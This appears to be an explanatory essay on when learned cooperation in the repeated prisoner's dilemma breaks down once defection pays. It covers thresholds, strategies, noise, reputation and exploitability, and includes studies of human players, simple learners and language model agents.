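# When Defection Starts to Pay: How Stable Is Learned Cooperation Among Agents?

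## The problem: a cooperative habit and a reason to break it

In game theory, an agent cooperates when it makes some sacrifice to benefit the group, and defects when it takes the action that gives it a higher payoff in the current round. People and computer programs can both learn to cooperate, from experience or from training. Circumstances may then change so that defecting, which used to leave an agent worse off overall, leaves it better off. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have all studied what agents do when this happens.

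Two companies each leave the buying of parts to a software agent. Every week the agents swap a crate of parts, and each has to ship before the other's crate arrives. Good parts cost more than rejects. If both agents ship good parts, each company clears $3,000 that week. If both ship rejects, each clears $1,000. If one ships rejects and receives good parts, its company clears $5,000 and the other clears nothing. Both agents have shipped good parts for two hundred weeks when one learns that the other's company will close on Friday. If it ships rejects this week and the other agent ships good parts as usual, its company will clear $5,000 instead of $3,000, and the other agent will have no later week in which to ship rejects back.

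A jump in prices could have the same effect even if the partnership continued. If a single cheat brought $50,000, the extra $47,000 would cover more than 23 weeks of soured trade in which the agent would lose $2,000 a week. The two-hundred-week record is the same in both cases, and what it predicts about the next crate depends on why the agent was shipping good parts.

### The prisoner's dilemma

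The weekly swap is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. (The name, and the story of two arrested accomplices, come from the mathematician Albert Tucker.) Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Four letters stand for what a player can earn, here in thousands of dollars:

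| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R, the reward: 3 | S, the sucker's payoff: 0 |
| **Player defects** | T, the temptation: 5 | P, the punishment: 1 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. If the co-player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the co-player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better either way, so two players who reason like this get 1 each when they could have had 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, players need to know only their own payoffs to reason this way. For repeated play, theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, which holds here because 6 is more than 5. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

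Different studies use different payoffs, which makes them hard to compare. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments, deal with this by subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by R − P. Mutual defection is then worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, and two numbers describe the rest:

- the temptation gain, g = (T − R)/(R − P), is the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator;
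- the sucker's loss, ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P), is the loss from cooperating with a defector.

For the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 the divisor is 2, so g = (5 − 3)/2 = 1 and ℓ = (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. Cheating a cooperator once therefore adds as much to a player's payoff as one round of mutual cooperation adds over mutual defection. Raising T from 5 to 50 increases g to 23.5 and leaves ℓ unchanged. The two numbers correspond to different reasons for defecting, since g matters to a player who expects cooperation and could exploit it, while ℓ matters to a player who fears that the co-player will defect.

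The normalisation assumes that multiplying all the payoffs by ten does not change behaviour. This seems about right for people, since Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers and found no significant effect of scaling on cooperation. The assumption is wrong for language models, which may play games with the same g and ℓ differently. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a game with g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1 at ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000 times the base payoffs. On average, a model's cooperation rate differed by 25 percentage points between its most and least cooperative scales.

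### Repetition

Two players who meet once have no reason to cooperate beyond goodwill. If they will meet again, a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. A supergame is one complete repeated game with the same co-player, and the continuation probability, δ, is the chance that another round follows. Experimenters use a random draw after each round to decide whether the game continues, a method that Roth and Murnighan introduced in 1978. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so a δ of 7/8 gives eight rounds on average and a δ of 1/8 gives 1.14.

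Mathematically, δ can equally well represent a discount on future payoffs. In an everyday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, customers tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones because they expect to come back.

In the crate example, the notice of closure reduces δ to zero and the jump in prices raises g. Both changes make defection more attractive, and for any given g, even the harshest punishment fails to deter it once δ falls below a critical value. A last round that both players know in advance is even worse for cooperation, because defection in that round removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. This process is called unravelling.

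### Five strategies

A strategy specifies a player's first move and its reply to everything that might follow. Five strategies recur throughout the research, and after the first move they all use at most the outcome of the last round. The table shows each strategy's next move, with C for cooperate and D for defect. Each column heading lists the player's own last move first, so "C, D" means the player cooperated and the co-player defected.

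| Strategy | First round | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always Defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the co-player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. It needs to remember only the last round, because if it defects after every outcome except mutual cooperation, one defection rules out mutual cooperation in all later rounds. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its own last move after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (P or S). These three strategies are conditional cooperators, meaning they keep cooperating only while the co-player's past moves meet some rule.

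Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift differ most after a mistake. Suppose two players with the same strategy have been cooperating, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and one defects once by accident. Two tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting, each copying the other, and average 2.5 a round instead of 3. Two grim-trigger players never return to cooperation and earn 1 a round from then on. Two win-stay lose-shift players both defect in the next round, get the low payoff of 1, and then switch back to cooperating.

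### What "stable" can mean

Researchers call cooperation stable in at least three senses, and the same pair of agents can pass one test and fail another.

In an **equilibrium**, neither player can earn more by changing only their own strategy. Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if δ is high enough, but two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any δ, so equilibrium does not guarantee cooperation. A stricter version, subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires the strategies to remain best responses after every possible history, including those neither player expected. Tit-for-tat generally fails this test. After the accident described above, with a long game ahead, the wronged player would earn 3 a round by forgiving but average 2.5 by retaliating.

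**Resistance to invasion.** Biologists imagine a population in which everyone plays the same strategy and higher earners leave more offspring, then ask whether a small group playing another strategy can take over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that no strategy in a repeated game can drive out every possible newcomer, because some newcomers behave exactly like the existing players. For example, if players who always cooperate join a population of tit-for-tat players, nobody defects and everybody earns the same. The unconditional cooperators can then spread by chance until a defector arrives who can exploit them.

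An agent may still be changing its behaviour in response to the rewards it earns. Reinforcement learning, for example, makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. Cooperation **persists under learning** if these changes keep leading the agent back to it.

Agents can keep cooperating even when cooperation is not an equilibrium. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) simulates pairs of Q-learners, simple programs that keep a running estimate of what each action earns and mostly choose the action with the higher estimate. The learners settled on mutual defection only when joint cooperation had little to offer. When it offered more, they cooperated for a large fraction of the time, even though each could have earned more in any given round by defecting. This cooperation came in cycles. The learners slipped into defection, their estimate of its value fell almost at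 once, and they went back to cooperating. Neither was punishing the other, since these programs keep no memory of past play.

Conversely, learning can break cooperation that is in equilibrium. Two grim-trigger strategies form an equilibrium when δ is high, but a learner that occasionally tries a random move will eventually defect against a grim trigger, which ends the cooperation permanently.

### Habit or incentive

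An agent may ship good parts because it weighs the value of future trade against the gain from cheating, or because two hundred profitable weeks have made shipping them a habit and it no longer makes that comparison. Both kinds of agent behave the same way until the payoffs change.

Watching agents cooperate for longer does not reveal which strategy they are using. Han and colleagues note that ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit Always Cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift equally well (grim trigger fits too), and that no method can tell these apart from those rounds alone. Messier play is also hard to classify, because it may not fit any of the rules being tested. Of the games that their software labelled as tit-for-tat, 94.6% matched none of the four rules it checked for.

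A language model agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, reads a description of its situation and writes out its next action, so researchers can study its choices simply by asking. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, gave models a list of points for choosing "Blue" or "Yellow" over 100 rounds and left out the name of the game. The points were 4, 3, 1 and 0, which makes g and ℓ both 0.5.

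Such agents often explain their moves, but the explanations are limited evidence of why they cooperate. *The Memory Curse* (2026) quotes two explanations from the same model, which cooperated both times. When it could see only the last two rounds, it wrote about the risk that undercutting would bring punishment. When it could see eighty, it wrote that both sides had cooperated all along and that continuing seemed safest. The first explanation suggests that the model was responding to incentives, and the second suggests mostly habit. Either may also be a plausible story about a choice that had some other cause.

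A better test is to change the payoffs and observe how behavior responds. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) did something close to this with people in *Habits of Virtue*. Participants first played about fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners. For one group, δ was 7/8 and g was 1/3, so cooperation was worthwhile. For the other, δ was 1/8 and g was 2/3. Defecting in that group gained 2 points immediately and risked less than half a point of expected future earnings, so cooperation could not be worthwhile. The first group learned to cooperate, and the second learned to defect.

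Everyone then played several one-shot games. One was the dictator game, in which a player divides a sum with a passive stranger and gains nothing by giving. People from the cooperative environment gave 22.7% of the money, and people from the other one gave 9.5%. The recipients had also taken part in the first stage, so the givers might have been repaying the group's kindness or unkindness. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the test online with 237 people and recipients who had not played any earlier games. The gap was similar, with people from the cooperative environment giving 27.4% and the others giving 16.5%.

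This is good evidence that an incentive can create a habit that outlasts it. The habit also seems unreflective, because the first stage had a clear effect on people who got at least one of three trick arithmetic questions wrong and no significant effect on those who got all three right, though there were only 31 of them. However, the experiment measured generosity in new games, not whether people keep cooperating with an old partner once defecting starts to pay, which is a harder test.

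Other work suggests that such habits last, but not indefinitely. *Facing the Grim Truth* reports a persistent bias towards cooperation in some people who played repeated dilemmas against robots, where kindness to the other player is hardly a motive. But Springer Nature Communities' *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?* describes an experiment with two laboratory sessions. Nobody thanked participants for being generous or minded when they were stingy at the first session, and they shared and donated less at the second.

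An agent that cooperates for the sake of future trade will stop once defecting becomes the better option, and anyone who knows g and δ can roughly predict when. One that cooperates from habit may continue past that point. That is reassuring, but it is also a warning sign, because a co-player who notices can take advantage of it. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews an earlier study in which language models cooperated at high rates that barely changed with δ or the reward for cooperating.

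No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Theory shows when defecting gives an agent a higher payoff, but not whether real agents notice. Laboratory experiments show what people do, usually for small sums and within an hour or two. Researchers can follow every update in simulated learners, but these learners are very simple. Tests of released language models show how the models behave but not why, and the scoring can be wrong. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) re-examined a repeated dilemma and found that the software had recorded 1,498 of 1,920 moves by the model Kimi K2 as defections when the model had returned no answer. Training experiments can establish causes because the researcher controls the reward, but most use small games. Market simulations and deployed systems are most like the example of the crates of parts, but they also make it hardest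 to know what the agents would have done under other incentives.

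## Theory: the point at which defecting pays

Game theorists can calculate exactly when defecting gives an agent a higher payoff than cooperating, if they know what the agent expects its co-player to do.

Consider a game in which two players earn 10 each if both cooperate and x each if both defect, where x is somewhere between 0 and 10. A player who defects on a cooperator earns 10 + x, and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting therefore adds exactly x to a player's payoff for the round, whatever the co-player does. Raising x makes cheating more profitable and also makes the collapse of cooperation less painful. In normalised terms, R − P is 10 − x, so g and ℓ both equal x/(10 − x). (Researchers have also tested language models on these payoffs.)

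### A co-player who is certain to retaliate

Suppose the agent knows that its co-player uses grim trigger. In normalised payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 1 a round and mutual defection is worth 0. If the agent always cooperates, it can expect 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). If it defects, it gets 1 + g now and 0 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, or equivalently δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

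The right-hand side is the critical continuation probability. In the example it is x/10, so the players need at least a 0.5 chance of another round when x = 5 and a 0.8 chance when x = 8. The sucker's loss ℓ does not appear because an agent that is certain of its co-player's strategy sees no risk of being exploited. A harsher punishment could not lower the threshold, because a player can always get the mutual-defection payoff by defecting, which makes permanent defection the worst that a co-player can threaten.

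Milder punishments deter defection only at a higher δ. Northwestern University's *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a set of lecture notes, works through a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, where g and ℓ are both 1. Grim trigger deters defection once δ reaches 0.5. If the co-player punishes for only three rounds and then forgives, δ has to be about 0.544, and with two rounds of punishment about 0.618. A single round is never enough in this game, because the defector loses exactly as much as it gained, but the loss comes one round later and is therefore discounted.

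Tit-for-tat forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again, and this opens up another way to cheat. An agent can defect once, cooperate in the next round while the co-player retaliates, and then be back where it started. Over those two rounds it gets 1 + g − δℓ instead of 1 + δ. Cooperating throughout is at least as good only if

δ ≥ g/(1 + ℓ).

If the detour raises the agent's total payoff once, it does so every time, so the agent does best by alternating between defection and cooperation. It could also defect for several rounds before returning to cooperation. But each extra round of defection shifts the total in the same direction, so we only need to check the two extremes, defecting once and defecting forever. For cooperation to be stable against tit-for-tat, δ must therefore be at least g/(1 + g) and at least g/(1 + ℓ).

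In the x-game g equals ℓ, and both conditions reduce to x/10. They differ for the two agents swapping crates of parts, where g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5. Grim trigger deters cheating there from δ = 1/2 and tit-for-tat only from δ = 2/3. At δ = 0.6, an agent facing tit-for-tat can expect $7,500 from always shipping good parts, $6,500 from always shipping rejects, and about $7,800 from alternating. Alternating averages only $2,500 a week against $3,000, but the $5,000 weeks come first. (The condition 2R > T + S, which theorists add to the repeated game, is what keeps g/(1 + ℓ) below 1.)

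By the same comparison, tit-for-tat is subgame perfect only if δ equals g/(1 + ℓ). Deterring the original defection requires δ to be at least this value, but a player who has just been cheated should retaliate rather than forgive only if δ is at most this value. In Northwestern University's example, tit-for-tat is subgame perfect only at δ = 1/2.

### The folk theorem

Once δ is above the threshold, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, but so can many other patterns of play. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If some pattern of moves gives each player a higher average payoff than they could guarantee themselves against a hostile co-player, then the repeated game has an equilibrium with those average payoffs whenever δ is close enough to 1.

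*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved this for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which players must be willing to carry out their threats. In the two-player construction, both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation, then return to the original pattern. If either deviates during the punishment, the punishment starts again. With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition that lets the punishers be rewarded without also rewarding the player they punished.

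In the x-game with x = 5, each player can guarantee 5 a round by always defecting. Both do better if they always cooperate, which gives each 10 a round, or take turns exploiting each other, which gives each an average of 7.5. In a more lopsided arrangement, one player always cooperates and the other defects every third round. The exploiter then averages 11.7 and the other player 6.7. The exploited player has no reason to start defecting if that would lead to mutual defection at 5 a round. If the players are patient enough, all of these arrangements are equilibria, and so is defecting forever.

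Some of these arrangements are possible even when steady cooperation is not. If δ is 0.3, the crate agents cannot sustain mutual cooperation, which needs 0.5, but they could still take turns being cheated. An agent whose turn it is to receive rejects gets nothing this week and $5,000 the next time the agents trade, and it can expect about $1,650 over the whole arrangement. If it refused, it would get $1,000 a week starting this week, for an expected total of about $1,430. So if δ falls below the critical value, the agents cannot sustain mutual cooperation every week, but they might still find something better than mutual defection.

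The theorem shows which equilibria are possible but doesn't predict which one will occur. Dal Bó and Fréchette object to the common assumption that players will cooperate whenever some equilibrium allows it. Whether players cooperate depends partly on how confident each is that the other will, a factor the grim trigger calculation left out.

### Doubt about the co-player

Suppose that the agent thinks its co-player uses grim trigger with probability p and Always Defect with probability 1 − p. It has to choose between the same two strategies. If it plays grim trigger, it earns 1/(1 − δ) against a fellow cooperator. Against a defector it loses ℓ in the first round and gets 0 afterwards. If it plays Always Defect, it earns 1 + g against grim trigger and 0 against another defector. Cooperating is at least as good when

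p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ ≥ p(1 + g).

Solving for p gives the belief threshold:

p* = (1 − δ)ℓ / (1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)).

Here is the same calculation in the original points. With δ = 0.8, the players expect five rounds in all. At x = 5, cooperating with a grim-trigger player earns 5 × 10 = 50 points. Defecting against one earns 15 points in the first round and 5 in each of the expected four that follow, for a total of 35. Against a defector, cooperating in the first round and defecting afterward earns 0 + 20 = 20 points, while defecting from the start earns 25. Cooperating therefore gains the agent 15 points if the co-player is a conditional cooperator and loses it 5 if not. The agent breaks even when 15p = 5(1 − p), which gives p* = 0.25.

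| x (with δ = 0.8) | Gain from cooperating with grim trigger | Loss from cooperating with Always Defect | Belief threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

At x = 2, trying to cooperate is worthwhile with almost any co-player. At x = 8, the agent would only break even, even if it were certain that its co-player would cooperate. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium from x = 2 to x = 8, so the critical continuation probability alone doesn't show how much harder cooperation becomes as x rises.

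A natural dividing line is p* = 1/2, where the agent gives the two strategies equal odds. Cooperation is risk dominant if it is a best response to such a co-player. Putting p = 1/2 into the inequality gives

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

For the x-game this is 2x/(10 + x), and with δ = 0.8 cooperation stops being risk dominant when x exceeds about 6.7. When x is between 6.7 and 8, two players could sustain cooperation in equilibrium, but neither would want to try it without good reason to trust the other. Laboratory experiments can test how well these thresholds predict what people do.

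*Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) solves the inequality for the minimum δ at a given belief p. At x = 5, that minimum is 0.67 if p is 0.5, 0.53 if p is 0.9, and 0.5 if p is 1. Talking before the game can raise p without changing any payoff, so players who can talk may be able to cooperate in games where silent players would not. Andres also points out that the sucker's payoff matters for every p below 1, so even an agent that is 90% sure of its co-player should take that payoff into account.

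Repeated games have infinitely many strategies, so considering only two needs justification. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues argue in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* that grim trigger is the most favourable case for cooperation. It can support full cooperation, it uses the harshest punishment, and it loses out for only one round if the co-player is a defector. Replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat would not change the totals in the table, as long as the alternative remains Always Defect. The simplification leaves out co-players who defect first but would cooperate later if given the chance. An agent that expects many of them might reasonably keep trying to cooperate for longer.

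### Larger groups

Adding players need not change the critical δ. Wolitzky (2022) points out in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that if everyone sees everything and a single defection ends cooperation, each member compares the gain from cheating with the value of future cooperation, and neither amount has to depend on group size.

Boczoń and colleagues study groups in which one defector spoils the outcome for everybody. A member's payoffs are those of the two-player game, with "everyone else cooperates" in place of "the co-player cooperates". The probability that all the others are conditional cooperators must therefore be at least p*. If a group has n members and each of the others is independently a conditional cooperator with probability p, this requires pⁿ⁻¹ ≥ p*. The minimum p is then p* to the power 1/(n − 1), which rises with n, so members of larger groups need more trust in each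 of the others.

With x = 5 and δ = 0.8, an agent needs 25% confidence in a single co-player. In a group of four it needs 63% confidence in each of the other three, and in a group of ten, 86% in each of the other nine. If it has 50% confidence in each co-player, it should cooperate up to x = 6.7 in a pair and up to x = 3.3 in a group of four. In a group of ten it should cooperate only if x is below 0.08, a level at which there is hardly any temptation to defect.

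A smaller temptation can offset the effect of a larger group, and Boczoń and colleagues calculated how much smaller it must be in their games. With δ at 0.75 and a temptation of $9, the required confidence was 0.33 for two players and 0.69 for four. Cutting the temptation to $1 lowered the four-player figure to 0.33. With ten players and the same $1 temptation, it was 0.69 again.

These results assume that the other members choose independently. If they will either all cooperate or all defect, group size makes no difference and the threshold remains p*. Nine copies of the same program might behave this way, while nine strangers probably fall somewhere between independent and identical choices.

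### A single large temptation

So far the temptation has been the same in every round. In the crate example, prices jumped once. Let G be the extra payoff from defecting in one exceptional round, measured in the same units as g. Against grim trigger, a defector gains G now and loses 1 in every later round that takes place. Those losses add up to δ + δ² + …, or δ/(1 − δ), so the agent should resist only if

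G ≤ δ/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.8 the limit is 4. In the x-game with x = 5, one unit is 5 points, so the agent should turn down a one-off gain of up to 20 points, four times the usual temptation. For the crate agents, the jump in prices raised G to 23.5. An agent would resist that only if δ were at least 23.5/24.5, or about a 96% chance each week that the trade will continue.

Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, applied this reasoning to firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. In their model, demand varies randomly, and all the firms see its current level before setting prices. A boom raises what a firm can gain by undercutting the others today, but not what it loses when they punish it, because that loss depends on average future demand. So firms should find it hardest to collude when demand is highest.

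Suppose two firms each make 10 in an ordinary year if they charge the monopoly price, and 100 in a boom, which comes one year in ten. The discount factor is 0.8. A firm that slightly undercuts its rival also takes the rival's share, so it gains an extra 10 in an ordinary year or 100 in a boom. Even if the firms colluded perfectly in every future year, the future profits at stake would be worth 76, which is more than enough to deter cheating in an ordinary year but not in a boom. The firms can still avoid a price war by lowering the boom price until each makes 60. Each firm then averages 15 a year, so the future profits at stake are worth 60, the same as the gain from undercutting in a boom.

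Rotemberg and Saloner also consider firms that can choose only between the monopoly price and open competition. These firms compete in booms and collude the rest of the time. In the example, they would average 9 a year instead of 15. Players in a prisoner's dilemma are similarly limited, because they cannot partly cooperate. If both recognise a round as exceptional, they can still excuse a defection in it and return to cooperating afterwards.

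The historical evidence for the model is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner cited price wars on the American railroads in the 1880s and in the car industry in the 1950s, both at times of high demand, and found that cement prices tended to fall when the economy grew. A later study of US manufacturing, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, although the pattern in industries with high margins fit the prediction.

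### Mistaken reports

A threat to punish defection deters nobody if defection goes unseen. Suppose that after each round both players see only a shared report of whether anyone defected, and that the report is wrong with probability e. Both players cooperate until a report of defection appears and then defect forever. Cooperation now ends by accident with probability e each round, so its total value falls from 1/(1 − δ) to

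V = 1/(1 − δ(1 − e)).

A real defection raises the chance of a bad report from e to 1 − e, so it adds δ(1 − 2e)V to the expected punishment. Errors weaken deterrence because a defector may escape punishment and an honest player may be punished anyway, which makes honesty worth less.

With δ at 0.8 and no errors, the largest temptation the players can resist is 4, as before. It falls to 2.3 if 10% of reports are wrong, to 1.3 if 20% are, and to 0.7 if 30% are. At x = 5 the temptation g is 1, so these players can sustain cooperation with an error rate of 20% but not 30%. A higher δ would let them tolerate more errors, but once more than a third of reports are wrong, this strategy cannot sustain cooperation at x = 5 for any δ.

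Less brittle strategies can do better. In 1994, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved a version of the folk theorem for noisy public information. As Wolitzky describes it, cooperation can survive a lot of noise if the reports make it statistically possible to tell that someone deviated and who it was. The noisier the reports, the closer δ has to be to 1, so that a small change in the odds of punishment carries a large enough loss to deter defection.

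Noise is a much bigger problem in large groups, especially if people see only a single total. In Wolitzky's example of pollution, many people use a shared body of water and each person's effect on it is partly random, so one person's behaviour rarely decides whether the total crosses the threshold for punishment. The chance of being decisive shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of people. If the group can only punish everyone together, incentives to cooperate disappear unless δ approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the group grows.

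Records of individual conduct avoid most of this difficulty. Each seller on eBay has a separate rating, so the amount of information grows with the number of sellers, and a cheat can lose business without anyone punishing the rest. Wolitzky reports that even anonymous strangers who meet at random can cooperate without records. If everyone who meets a defector starts defecting too, defection spreads through the population and eventually reaches the person who began it. This deters a patient enough player, but one mistake can also ruin cooperation for everybody.

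### A known last round

All the thresholds assume that another round is always possible. If players know in advance which round is the last, they will defect in every round. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* shows this with a game that pays each player 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. In the final round, nobody can be punished later, so both players defect and get 1 each, whatever happened before. This adds 1 to every payoff in the second-to-last round, so defection is still the better choice there. The same argument applies to every earlier round.

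Cooperation unravels in a game with a known last round, whether it has ten rounds or a thousand, whereas a game with δ = 0.8 can support cooperation even though it lasts only five rounds on average. Cooperation can also unravel in a game that doesn't end. If both players can see that the temptation to defect will be irresistible in round ten, and that a defection then will end cooperation for good, round ten works like a last round.

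The argument also requires the final round to be common knowledge, meaning that both players know when it is, know that the other knows, and so on without limit. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. Only one of the crate agents had heard that the other's company would close. That agent gains by shipping rejects in the final week, but the other has no reason to defect first.

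### Reputation

Players might also be unsure what type of player they face. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that even slight doubt can keep cooperation from unravelling for most of a long game. Suppose Ann is rational, but her opponent Bob thinks there is a small probability ε that she can only play tit-for-tat. There is no discounting, and both know how many rounds there will be.

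If Ann ever defects when tit-for-tat would have cooperated, Bob learns that she is rational. Both players then defect for the rest of the game, by the usual unravelling argument. Ann gets at most 1 + g in the round when she reveals that she is rational, and nothing after that.

Suppose that n rounds remain and Ann has behaved like a tit-for-tat player. Bob could cooperate until she defects. He would earn n if she is a tit-for-tat player and lose at most ℓ if she isn't. His expected payoff is therefore at least εn − ℓ, which is large for large enough n, however small ε is. Ann can get nearly as much as Bob by copying tit-for-tat, since a tit-for-tat player never falls behind by more than the difference in payoffs from one exploitation. With enough rounds left, copying must earn her more than the single payoff of 1 + g from defecting.

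Kreps and colleagues calculated that Ann will certainly copy tit-for-tat while more than (2(1 + g) + 4ℓ + 2ε)/ε rounds remain. In the x-game with x = 5, this is 82 rounds if ε is 0.1 and 802 if ε is 0.01. The threshold doesn't depend on the game's total length, so in a game of 10,000 rounds, a 1% doubt keeps Ann playing tit-for-tat for at least the first 9,198. Bob could still defect occasionally then, but Kreps and colleagues also limit how often, and in any equilibrium that the players could not both improve on, neither defects until near the end. These bounds are loose, so cooperation may break down much later than they suggest.

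Even if Bob knows that Ann is rational, she will still act like a tit-for-tat player if she is not sure that he knows. She hopes to convince him that she is one, and he will pretend to believe it because he profits too. Kreps and colleagues extend this argument to further layers of uncertainty about what each player knows about the other.

This result depends heavily, however, on what kind of irrational player Bob suspects Ann might be. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that an arbitrarily small probability of irrationality can produce any outcome the folk theorem allows in an infinite game, depending on the type of irrationality. A small suspicion that Ann plays tit-for-tat supports cooperation, but suspicion of another type could support the lopsided arrangement in which one player earns 11.7 and the other 6.7. Reputation therefore helps explain cooperation only if there is independent reason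 to think that irrational players are most likely to be conditional cooperators.

Kreps and colleagues assume players who can reason this through. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) instead simulates populations that play games with a fixed number of rounds, where the more successful strategies spread. Defection eventually exploited and eliminated cooperation, as the unravelling argument suggests. But this could take a very long time, and until then the populations could seem to have settled into partial cooperation.

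## Theory: which cooperative habits can be exploited

A co-player that works out an agent's learned strategy for cooperating can look for the reply that earns it the most. The strategy is exploitable if some opponent can earn more against it than from mutual cooperation, while the agent using it earns less. We can check whether a strategy is safe by calculating the best reply to it and what each side then earns.

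### The best reply to each strategy

The table below uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and assumes a game so long that only the average payoff per round matters. It adds one strategy, generous tit-for-tat, which works like tit-for-tat except that it cooperates with probability q after the other player defects.

| Strategy | Opponent's best reply | Opponent's average | Owner's average | Owner's average against Always Defect |
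|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | Always defect | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Always cooperate or always defect | 3 | 3 or 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/4 | Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/2 | Alternate defection and cooperation | 3.25 | 2 | 0.5 |

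Always Cooperate is the most exploitable strategy. A crate agent using it would ship good parts every week and get rejects in return, losing $3,000 a week compared with honest trade. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are both safe in a long game if δ is above the threshold from the last section.

Win-stay lose-shift is a borderline case. Against a co-player who always defects, it cooperates and gets 0, switches to defection and gets 1, treats that as a bad result too, and switches back. The defector alternates between 5 and 1, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. With any discounting, defection is better because the 5 comes first. At δ = 0.8, the defector expects 16.1 points instead of 15, while the win-stay lose-shift player's total falls from 15 to 2.2, so a small incentive to exploit can cause the victim a large loss. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee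 and Nowak, 2018) gives the general conditions, under which win-stay lose-shift deters defection only if δ is greater than g. Here g is 1, so no δ is high enough.

### How much forgiveness is safe

Forgiveness shortens the feuds that tit-for-tat players fall into after a mistake. When two generous players meet, the wronged one forgives with probability q. If it retaliates, the other player forgives with the same probability, and so on. An accident therefore leads to (1 − q)/q retaliations on average, which is three when q is 1/4 and two when q is 1/3.

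But the more an agent forgives, the less its co-player loses by cheating. An opponent that always defects gets 5 when the agent forgives and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of

5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q.

This is no more than 3 as long as q is at most 1/2. The opponent could instead alternate. It earns 5 when it defects, because generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation. In the next round it cooperates, and it gets 3 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Its average is

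(5 + 3q)/2,

which is no more than 3 only if q is at most 1/3. Alternating is the more profitable way to cheat here, so 1/3 is the highest safe rate of forgiveness.

In normalised payoffs, Hilbe and colleagues' limit on forgiveness is the smaller of 1 − g/(1 + ℓ) and 1/(1 + g). Both fall as g rises, so a safe habit can become exploitable even if the agent doesn't change. For example, if an agent forgives a quarter of all defections and T rises from 5 to 5.5, the limit drops from 1/3 to 1/6. An opponent can then average 3.125 by alternating between cooperation and defection, while the agent's average drops from 3 to about 2.4.

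A shorter expected game has a similar effect. With discounting, the limit set by alternation becomes 1 − g/(δ(1 + ℓ)), which is also 1/6 at δ = 0.8. It reaches zero at δ = 2/3, and below that even ordinary tit-for-tat fails to deter cheating.

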